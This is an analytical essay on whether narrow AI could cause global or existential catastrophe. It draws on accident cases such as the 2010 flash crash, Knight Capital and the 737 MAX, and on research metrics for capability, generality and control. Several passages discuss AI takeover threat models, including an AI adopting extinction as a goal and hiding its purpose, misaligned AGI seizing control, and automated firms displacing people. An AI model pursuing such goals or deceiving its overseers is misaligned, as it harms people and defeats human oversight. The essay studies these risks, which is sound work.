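In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) replied to critics who thought that AI could cause a catastrophe only through a long series of events, each of which had to happen. "Disjunctive" means that there are several paths to disaster and any one of them would be enough, so people would have to block them all.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Take five independent events, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening.

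- If any one of them would cause a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.
- If a catastrophe requires all of them, the risk is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

The same calculation applies to people, so a dangerous tool becomes a bigger risk as more of them can use it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to increase that number greatly. But many attempts would fail, and the newcomers might be less skilled.

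Most real risks combine chains of conditions that must all be met with sets of alternatives, any one of which is enough. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* treats the risk from any single AGI project as a chain that is fairly unlikely to be completed, and the risk from all projects over time as a set of alternatives. Risks from narrow AI have a similar structure. A biological attack, for example, requires someone who wants to carry it out, a tool good enough to help, and success in making and releasing the pathogen. If each step had a 20 per cent chance, the attack would have a 0.8 per cent chance. Five separate paths of this kind would bring the total to about 4 per cent.

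All these calculations assume that the events are independent, which is doubtful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that competition may weaken safeguards and that failures within organisations may give AI more access to the outside world, so one kind of problem can lead to another. If the five events in the first example all had the same cause, and therefore happened together or not at all, the "any of these" risk would fall from 41 to 10 per cent, and the "all of these" risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 10 per cent.

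Neither side can therefore settle the argument by counting scenarios or conditions. Several dozen scenarios may amount to only a few separate risks, and a long chain of conditions may be more likely than it looks if one event tends to bring about the next.

### When a person supplies the plan

Carlsmith's case for worrying about AI requires a machine with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. But the machine may need only the capability if a person can supply the planning and awareness. The argument has three steps:

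1. Someone builds a system that is extremely good at certain tasks but cannot plan strategically and does not understand its situation.
2. A person who wants power takes charge of it. This person breaks a plan into tasks that the system can do, makes the important decisions, hides the operation from anyone who might interfere and expands it as it succeeds.
3. Everyone else permanently loses power or dies, much as they would if the machine had made the plan itself.

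In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips works out that human bodies contain useful material and kills everyone to get it. In an altered version, the machine is brilliant at production but has no plans of its own, and its owner uses it to take over the world, which is no better for the victims than if the plan had been the machine's.

A more realistic case would be an intelligence agency with a system that excels at breaking into computers and manipulating people. The staff would choose the targets and decide when to act and when to hide, and the system would carry out the hacking and manipulation. People did all the planning for Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

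Other people have the motive and the ability to organise an attack but lack a good enough weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released poisonous fumes on several Tokyo subway lines in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. A specialised tool might have helped such a group greatly, if it could also have overcome the practical problems of making and spreading the weapon.

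Critics can reply that this is only the familiar problem of dual-use technology, which people can use for good or harm. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens have no agency either. Defenders answer that AI differs because it can be useful in many fields, costs almost nothing to copy and can keep improving. Narrow systems also cost almost nothing to copy, but they are not useful in many fields, and the intelligence agency's system is itself fairly broad. The argument shows that a machine can be dangerous without plans of its own, but not that it can be dangerous without a wide range of skills. A truly narrow tool would leave more of the work to its user.

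Another objection is that the person and the machine together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the example confirms the theory it was meant to correct. This is partly a dispute about words, but the distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ, as respondents to the 2023 forum question pointed out. People working together also send messages and move money, which investigators may notice. Human involvement limits the danger too, because one person can direct only so many systems at once.

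Solving alignment would not prevent misuse, because a would-be dictator needs a machine that obeys. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes this as a dilemma for AGI: a badly aligned system might take over, while a well-aligned one could give its controllers more power than anyone can safely hold. A narrow tool is unlikely to give them as much power, but its obedience does not make it safer.

Defenders of the argument also say that machines could gain specialised abilities years before they can plan for themselves, so misuse deserves attention first. That gap has largely closed for frontier general models, because many now work as agents. The point still applies to specialised systems that cannot plan and may never be able to.

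### Whether the harm would be permanent

These arguments are better at showing that narrow AI could contribute to a global catastrophe than that it could cause an existential one. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two questions with a formula, which in words is:

Existential risk = (chance of catastrophe × chance that the loss is permanent if it happens) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

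If a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance and only one in a hundred such catastrophes led to permanent loss, the first part would come to 0.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why evidence about the chance of a catastrophe can be a very poor guide to the total. The last term covers slow changes, such as an irreversible transfer of power from people to machines.

Human extinction would be especially hard to cause. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer describes how a team of three at RAND looked for ways AI might kill everyone. They concluded that even detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens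 could come close to killing everyone, but something would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Very powerful greenhouse gases could also make the planet uninhabitable if someone secretly made enough of them, but none of these extinctions could happen by accident.

Vermeer's team found that an AI would need to do all four of these things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society began to collapse. Human conspirators using a narrow tool could provide the goal, the equipment and the deception themselves. Keeping going through a collapse would be much harder for them, because they would need food, electricity and each other, and might be dying from their own weapon. This seriously weakens the case that misuse could cause extinction.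 It is a weaker objection to the risk of a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions, because the disease could spread without further help from its makers.

A permanent dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, and it would not require killing the whole population. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that narrow AI could support one through worldwide surveillance. The argument about a person who supplies the plan relies on a similar outcome, but it mostly assumes that the dictatorship would last. Human rulers die, and their supporters may turn against them or fight over the succession. Surveillance could make rebellion much harder, but Turchin and Denkenberger expect such a society to be fragile and think it might collapse completely.

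Sotala describes a less direct route, in which a disaster that killed hundreds of millions could weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to cooperate or plan ahead. Another AI project might then go out of control and do even more damage. In that case, narrow AI could be the first cause of an existential catastrophe, though a more general system might complete it.

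## The view that ordinary failures of simple systems are the larger danger

Some of the worst software failures on record involved programs with almost no intelligence. Engineers who study accidents tend to think that the harm a system can do depends mostly on where people use it and how much they trust it. On this view, a mediocre program can cause a disaster, even if it can't plan and has no exceptional ability, when people use it for an important task and nobody catches its mistakes in time.

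Ordinary failures of simple systems have clearly been the larger danger so far. Simple programs have run banks, aircraft and power stations for decades, and some have killed people, while no superintelligence has killed anyone. It is much less clear that this will remain so, or that ordinary failures could ever grow into a global catastrophe, because most accidents stay local.

### Why the setting matters

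System safety is the branch of engineering that deals with hazards in complicated technology. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies its lessons to AI. Engineers in this tradition treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, so examining the software alone cannot establish that the system is safe.

Reliability is different from safety. A program can do exactly what its designers specified every time and still cause an accident because they specified the wrong thing. An unreliable program can be fairly safe if someone checks its work. Dobbe, responding to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, complained that it concentrated on technical repairs to AI models and contained too little about the organisations that use them.

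Four conditions make a simple fault much more dangerous:

- Tight coupling: the parts of a system affect one another so quickly and directly that a fault spreads before anyone can isolate it. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the idea well known in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A factory with a month's supply of parts is loosely coupled to its suppliers, while one that receives parts an hour before it needs them is tightly coupled.
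- Speed: software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before a person notices the first one.
- Over-trust: people give a system work that it was never built for, or stop checking it because it is usually right.
- Shared failure: every copy of a program has the same faults, so many machines can fail together. People make mistakes too, but they rarely all make the same one on the same morning.

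### The flash crash of 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs drove down US share prices by reacting to one another. Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt, and there were fewer buyers than usual. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives a summary of the official inquiry by two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. They described this sequence:

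1. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a US share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to account for 9 per cent of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then tried to get rid of them, often by selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
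3. This frantic trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared.
4. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.
5. At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Some buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

The fund company had sold a similar number of contracts before, using both people and more careful programs. The first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell then, whereas this time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

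By the time the contracts recovered, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy used programs that paused trading when prices moved too far. When many of them paused at once, some shares had almost no buyers, and a few sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. The firms' separate pauses made things worse, although an exchange had helped by pausing everyone's trading together.

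None of the high-frequency programs had to malfunction for this to happen. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, and found that the high-frequency traders kept trading in their usual way as prices collapsed.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, puts the temporary loss from the crash at more than $1 trillion and credits people with reversing the damage afterwards. People did cancel the worst trades, but speed had made the crash possible, and an equally fast safeguard helped to end it. The fall in the E-mini ended during an automatic pause far too short for anyone to work out what was happening.

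### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroking firm that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of old code it had forgotten to delete. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until it had filled a customer's large one. In 2005 engineers moved the part that counted the shares and stopped Power Peg when the order was filled, and they did not test whether it still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but not the eighth. The new software used a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server started Power Peg, which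 kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent this or limit the damage. An internal system sent them 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts. Senior staff then saw a huge number of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

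The harm ended when Knight stopped sending orders. Knight bore most of the loss and combined with another trading company the next year. Some other traders also got worse prices. Knight later agreed to pay the SEC $12 million. The SEC said the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

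### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators criticised Boeing for making the program rely on a single sensor. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS had no second reading to check it against.

In October 2018 a Lion Air jet crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* describes how, in both cases, false data from one sensor caused the flight-control software MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

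Boeing trusted pilots to correct any mistake that MCAS made. US guidelines assume that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. But Courthouse News reports that in Boeing's own tests, diagnosing and responding to the fault took more than ten seconds, a delay that could be fatal. Human supervision is a poor safeguard if the person doesn't have time to understand what the machine is doing.

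One of the Indonesian investigators said that nine contributing factors had to occur together for the Lion Air jet to crash. Other aircraft of the same type had the same weakness, so a very similar crash soon followed, even though a combination of nine events sounds extremely unlikely. The crashes show why it is unsafe to multiply small probabilities as if the events were independent.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the aircraft's two crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on very weak government oversight. Boeing and the US aviation regulator both suggested that the aircraft's approval had followed the rules. The committee argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the rules were inadequate. Regulators stopped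 the harm by grounding the aircraft, but only after the second crash. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that the affair also cost Boeing billions of dollars.

### The Slammer worm

In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer spread across the internet faster than anyone could respond. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software, and its entire code took up only 376 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Starting from a single machine, growth at that rate follows a simple formula:

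Infected machines after t seconds = 2^(t ÷ 8.5)

The Slammer worm infected roughly 75,000 machines. At a constant doubling rate, it would have reached that number in about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. It took somewhat longer because its copies soon clogged the network with their own traffic, but it still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

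Slammer caused damage by flooding networks with traffic, which led to cancelled flights and cash machines that stopped working. It did not delete or steal anything. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the worm disabled a computer display of safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the operators had an older backup that did not depend on the computer. Network operators contained the worm by blocking its traffic, and owners could protect their machines with a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

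Slammer was much simpler than the worms that Turchin and Denkenberger imagine, which could find new flaws and adapt to different hardware. It could exploit only one flaw, and it could not infect a computer once that flaw was patched.

### Which of these cases involved AI

Most modern definitions of AI would exclude the programs at the centre of these four cases. The fund's selling program, Power Peg and MCAS followed fixed rules, and Slammer only sent copies of itself to random addresses. Some of the high-frequency traders may have used more sophisticated methods, but the official account of the flash crash doesn't depend on that. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, does include a report on the flash crash, so its editors evidently define AI more broadly.

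If a fixed rule can cause this much harm, a trained model in the same job can too. A critic could call these failures software engineering problems that have little to do with AI, which is a fair point about who should deal with them but doesn't make narrow AI any safer. Some faults may also be harder to find in a trained model. An engineer could have found Knight's error by comparing the software on eight servers, but nobody can yet read through a large neural network and find every situation in which it will make a mistake.

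Engineers can often understand simple software completely, if they take the trouble, and a narrow task gives them fewer situations to test. The cases show that people can make a simple system dangerous, but not whether a more intelligent one would have done better. A system that could recognise an absurd order might have stopped Knight Capital's losses within seconds.

### Waymo's driverless cars

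Waymo's cars are the clearest example of a narrow AI system that people trust with their lives and that works well. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

This is strong evidence that handing important work to a narrow system need not make people less safe. The alternative to a machine is often a tired or distracted person. If driverless cars prevent most injuries, delaying them allows injuries that a list of software accidents leaves out.

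Waymo's driverless cars can all make the same kind of mistake. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and one of the problems still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

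A fleet of cars can have a low average number of crashes and still carry a small risk of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 human drivers each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on any day. They will average one crash a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. Now suppose that 10,000 driverless cars crash only on one day in 50,000, when a shared fault makes all of them crash. They average only 0.2 crashes a day, 80 per cent fewer than the human drivers, but when they do crash there are 10,000 crashes in one day.

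Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars have a fault of this kind, and it would be surprising if thousands of cars in different places met the same fatal situation at once. A faulty update or a hack seems a more likely cause. The 270 million miles provide good evidence about ordinary injuries but very little about such rare events. Even for deaths the sample is small, since American drivers normally have only about three or four fatal crashes over that distance.

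### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Some researchers think many limited harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), distinguishes between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years, until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas has very little effect but the combined effect may be irreversible.

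The argument depends on three features of modern societies. Small changes can have disproportionately large effects, failures in one area can spread to others, and the effects can feed back into the original problem. For example, false news might make people distrust banks, a bank run might then damage the economy, and the hardship might make people more likely to believe false news.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2035, when convincing fake videos have made it hard to know what is true and hackers can use household appliances to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse, people riot, and governments cannot cooperate because people trust neither them nor one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

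This story is only partly about simple systems, because it assumes that frontier AI runs much of the connected world and that small laboratories can use AI to design deadly pathogens. The surveillance and unstable markets would need much less intelligence, but the story doesn't show that they would be enough without the rest.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Connectedness explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic could just as well be an example of recovery, since most of the economies it disrupted were growing again within a couple of years.

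It is also unclear whether the damage would accumulate. That depends on whether failures weaken a society faster than repairs restore it. In a hypothetical society, resilience starts at 100 points, and each year failures remove 5 points while repairs restore 4. After 40 years it would have 60 points left, and a shock of 70 would break it. If repairs restored 5 points a year, its resilience would still be 100, and it would survive the same shock.

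The accident cases give mixed evidence on whether people learn from failures. After the flash crash, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, which should have made the market more resilient. But Knight learned almost nothing from its first mistake, and the 737 MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash. Societies find it easier to learn from a plane crash, which has a date and a list of victims, than from a slow loss of trust.

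Kasirzadeh accepts that the hypothesis needs more support and proposes testing it with computer simulations. Kasirzadeh also argues that there is no inherent reason to think accumulative risks are less likely than decisive ones. That may be true, but no one has estimated either likelihood, so the argument doesn't show how likely an accumulative catastrophe is.

### Critch's failures without a culprit

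The AI researcher Andrew Critch is more interested in disasters that no single person or machine causes. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave the group.

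Critch's longest example is the "production web". Companies automate their management because those that don't will fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. Eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. Competition pushes the companies in this direction whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. This story requires AI that can run whole companies and robots that can build almost anything, so it is not about simple systems.

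Another scenario, the "flash war", requires a much less capable AI, which could be no more intelligent than MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two hostile countries each build a system to detect an attack, and each promises to respond by annihilating the other. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that has not happened. Everyone dies, whether the machines retaliate automatically or officers follow orders to act on the alarm.

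Critch accepts that a war started by a false alarm would also be an accident, and that better detectors would make it less likely. But a false alarm could start a war only because both countries had chosen to deter each other with threats of annihilation. Reducing that hostility might therefore do more good than improving the detectors.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was wrong. He could have been mistaken, and another officer might have trusted the system. The case suggests that a person can be a safeguard, but only with enough time and freedom to disbelieve the system.

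Critch also applies the idea to tight coupling. When a tightly coupled system goes wrong, engineers often fix it by connecting its parts even more closely, which creates new problems that call for further connections. A system can become fragile in this way without anyone wanting it to.

Reviewers of the essay disagreed about its importance. One thought it corrected a common mistake among AI safety researchers, who tend to look for a single machine that takes over the world. But the same reviewer doubted Critch's assumption that companies always adopt the most efficient method, since large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may object to automation. Another thought the biggest problems do involve machines with goals, and so called the essay a distraction.

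Of the recorded accidents, only the flash crash fits Critch's account well. Many firms' programs contributed to it, and most of them were working normally, but investigators identified one company whose program had started the heaviest selling. At Knight and Boeing, they found particular people who had made bad decisions or failed to check something. Most of these disasters therefore had identifiable culprits, though a failure without one may be possible on a much larger scale.

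### From local to global harm

These accidents were far smaller than a global catastrophe. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, while Sotala's threshold for a catastrophic risk is ten million deaths, about 29,000 times as many. Examining what kept each accident from becoming worse helps in judging whether a simple failure could ever do that much harm.

| Case | What limited the harm | What could remove the limit |
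|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Trading paused, prices recovered and exchanges cancelled the worst trades | Banks or other vital firms collapse before prices recover |
| Knight Capital | Most of the loss fell on one firm | Many large firms run the same faulty software |
| 737 MAX | Regulators could ground one type of aircraft, and airlines had others | The same fault affects something that people cannot do without |
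| Slammer | The worm used one flaw and did not try to destroy anything | A worm uses many flaws and permanently damages equipment |
| Waymo's freeway errors | Nobody was hurt, and the company could suspend the service | One company's cars carry most traffic and receive a faulty update together |

Some of these limits are weaker than they look, because a single ordinary mistake can already cause trouble around the world. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved, but within hours the crashes had grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in many countries.

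Technicians could repair the computers hit by the CrowdStrike failure by deleting the faulty file and restarting them, and most were working again within about two weeks. Hospitals and airlines used pen and paper in the meantime. A global failure becomes a catastrophe only if it does lasting damage or continues for so long that people run out of food, water or medicine.

That would probably require the same fault to affect many essential services, the backups to fail as well, and repairs to take months. A worm that wrecked the large transformers in power grids might meet the last condition, because manufacturers can take a year or more to replace them. However, grids use many kinds of equipment, and a program that could damage most of them would need either very careful human designers or much more ability than Slammer had.

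The lack of a global catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. If simple software had a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year, the world would still have had about a 60 per cent chance of getting through the past 50 years without one. At 6 per cent a year, the chance would have been only about 5 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high risk implausible, but it does not rule out a lower one that would still be alarming. It also comes mostly from a time when people depended on software much less than they do now.

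The most important limit on this danger may be that people can still switch a faulty system off. Airlines could manage without the 737 MAX, and Waymo's passengers could find another way to travel. Switching a system off gets harder as people forget how to do its work or dismantle the older equipment. That would bring us closer to the situation Turchin and Denkenberger fear, where a long shutdown is itself a disaster.

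## The view that intelligence is not a single scale

Some researchers think the phrase "far below human level" has no clear meaning until someone names the abilities it refers to. In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy follows the philosopher Aaron Sloman and prefers to think of intelligence as a space with many dimensions, in which AI systems occupy points unlike those of any animal. Bundy rejects the idea of a single line, like an IQ scale, on which each animal species has a place and AI is gradually moving up.

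Even performance on a single type of puzzle can be hard to reduce to one scale. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compared 48 people with 12 computer programs at completing series of letters. Two of the programs looked only for series that advance by regular steps. They solved some difficult series of that kind and did very well overall, but failed on easy series that followed other rules. One of them outscored a human participant with more consistent results. Whether that program ranks above or below the person depends on how much mistakes on easy series count.

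Supporters of this view want to measure several properties separately and then ask how each one affects a particular risk. The view does not imply that weak systems are safe or that they are dangerous.

### Plotting success against difficulty

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, propose capability, generality and control as three such properties. Their paper came out of a project at Cambridge. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says the project examined whether general systems with limited capability might be safer than more capable specialised ones.

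They begin with an agent characteristic curve, which plots a system's success rate, from 0 to 1, on the vertical axis against difficulty on the horizontal axis. The idea comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that accounts for the difficulty of each test question.

Capability is the area under the curve:

Capability = ∫ s(h) dh

Here s(h) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty h. An average score depends heavily on which questions the examiner includes. Adding a thousand impossible questions would lower the average towards zero but would not change the area under s(h).

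Generality is how steeply the curve falls as difficulty increases. A highly general system succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and then fails abruptly. If two curves enclose the same area, the one that drops more sharply stays high for longer, so a sharper drop means more reliable success on easier tasks.

The 2020 paper does not give an exact formula for steepness. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later supplied one, using a quantity they call spread:

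Spread = √(2M − capability²), where M = ∫ h × s(h) dh

Generality = 1 ÷ spread

M is larger when a system's successes are on harder tasks. For a given capability, the spread is therefore smallest when the system succeeds only on the easiest tasks.

### Two agents with the same capability

Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A steady agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while a patchy agent solves half the tasks at every difficulty.

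| | Steady agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% up to 5, then 0% | 50% from 0 to 10 |
| Capability | 5 | 5 |
| Spread | 0 | 5 |
| Generality | Infinite | 0.2 |

The steady agent is easier to make safe. If its owner gives it only tasks below difficulty 4, it will never fail. Under the same rule, the patchy agent would fail half the time. The steady agent is also easier to test, since a perfectly general agent that solves one task will solve every easier one. Its owner can use a few tests near its limit to predict how it will do on other tasks.

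The steady agent may also be harder to misuse. If the dangerous tasks are all above difficulty 5, it can't help with any of them, while the patchy agent solves half. If the patchy agent's success on each attempt is a matter of luck, someone who tries five times has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

All this assumes that people can judge a task's difficulty in advance, which is often the hardest part. The choice of difficulty measure can also change which program ranks as most capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. A neural network ranked first when they measured difficulty by how many similar flowers belonged to another species, but a much simpler statistical method ranked first when they used the number of questions a decision tree needed to identify a flower.

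The curve can also hide differences between patchy agents. One agent might have an even chance of solving any task, while another, a specialist, might solve every task of one kind and none of another. Both would have the same curve, but the specialist's owner can make it dependable by giving it only the kind of task it can do, as people already do with chess programs. Patchiness is most dangerous when nobody knows which tasks the agent will fail.

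This technical sense of generality is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is narrow in the usual sense. A chess program that beats every opponent up to a certain strength and loses to everyone stronger would have perfect generality, even though it can only play chess. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure does not capture performance across very different areas, but they use it because they have no agreed list of areas to count.

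### Control in a world with pits

Control is meant to capture how reliable and deliberate an agent's behaviour is. Burden and Hernández-Orallo define it for an imaginary grid, where an agent moves one square at a time and tries to reach a goal before time runs out. Some squares are pits that an agent cannot leave once it enters.

The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the chance that an agent moving at random would reach the goal. If random moves succeed 20 per cent of the time, the difficulty is 0.8. An agent's risk is its chance of falling into a pit, averaged over all the grids it might face.

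The definition of control uses entropy, a measure of how widely something is spread over different possibilities:

Entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Control = maximum entropy − entropy of the squares visited

In the first formula, p is the share of the agent's visits that go to a particular square, and Σ means adding up the results for all the squares. On a board of 64 squares, entropy is highest, at 6 bits, when an agent visits every square equally often. An agent that visits only 8 squares, once each, has an entropy of 3 bits, so its control is also 3 bits. A random walker has very little control.

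An agent's overall control is its average over only the grids where it will probably succeed. The researcher decides how probable success has to be.

### How the properties affect risk

Low capability is dangerous when people rely on a system to do a job properly. Burden and Hernández-Orallo call this a "known unknown" because people know that an incompetent system may fail, but not exactly when. The accidents at Boeing and Knight Capital suggest that this is too optimistic, because the danger is known only if someone has noticed that the system is incompetent.

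Higher capability brings "unknown unknowns". A more capable system can reach more situations and find solutions that its designers did not think of, with unplanned side effects. Once it is better than people at a task, they cannot fully predict how it will do it. Someone who could predict every move of a champion chess program could play as well as it does. This applies to narrow systems as much as to general ones, but what a narrow system can affect limits the surprises. A brilliant plan for running a chemical plant might cause harm that a brilliant chess move would not.

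Generality can both raise and lower risk. A system that can handle more tasks takes longer to check, but it is more predictable if it succeeds at all the easy ones. Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect an agent with more control to pose less risk, because an agent that acts deliberately is easier to predict. They add that this helps only if the agent's goals are compatible with safety. For example, a guided missile that always hits its target has a lot of control but is still dangerous.

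The paper also uses "control" to mean power over the surroundings. More of this power can increase risk, because it gives a system new ways to act and may leave people with less freedom. The two senses are easy to confuse. A thermostat can be very reliable without having much power, while an unreliable program in charge of a dam has a lot of power.

### Whether more control means fewer falls

Burden and Hernández-Orallo offer a short argument that more control makes an agent less likely to fall into a pit:

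1. The maximum entropy is fixed, so an agent can gain control only by visiting a less varied set of squares.
2. In a grid where it usually succeeds, this means that it makes fewer moves off the successful path.
3. Fewer stray moves mean fewer chances to enter a pit.

The argument works for agents that fall because they stray from the path, but not for every agent. For example, a board of 64 squares might have a pit next to the direct route across it. One agent takes the direct route, which covers 8 squares, and has a 1 per cent chance of stepping into the pit. Another takes a long detour around the pit, visits 16 squares and never falls. The first agent has nearly 3 bits of control and the second has 2, so the agent with more control is more dangerous. Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggest that it may be better to adjust control for difficulty, which might deal with some cases like this.

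Averaging over only the grids where the agent usually succeeds may also leave out most of its falls into pits. An agent that has fallen into a pit cannot reach the goal, so in a grid where it succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, it falls at most 5 per cent of the time. An agent could therefore gain control in grids where it was already fairly safe and become more dangerous in the others.

The grid also rules out doing harm while succeeding, because every successful path avoids the pits, but outside the grid a system can do damage while completing its task. In the flash crash of 2010, for example, the mutual fund's program followed an entirely predictable rule and sold all the contracts it was supposed to sell.

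Burden and Hernández-Orallo use the grid world only as an illustration. They present their work as a position paper, say their definitions are specific to that setting, and report no experiment with the pits. They make a good case for separating the three properties, but they do not establish how any of them affects risk in a bank or a power station.

### Experiments on capability and side effects

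Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh later used a richer game, SafeLife, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*. They trained agents to build patterns of living cells in marked places and then go to an exit. The boards also contained green cells that the agents were supposed to leave alone, but their reward did not depend on doing so. This imitates the common mistake of forgetting to tell a system about something its designers care about.

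The researchers trained agents with two standard methods, DQN and PPO, and tested each agent on 13,000 games. An agent's side-effect score is 0 if it leaves the green cells undisturbed and 1 if it destroys them all.

| Agent | Training steps | Games passed | Average side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 million | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN | 30 million | 30% | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68% | 0.32 |
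| PPO | 30 million | 71% | 0.24 |
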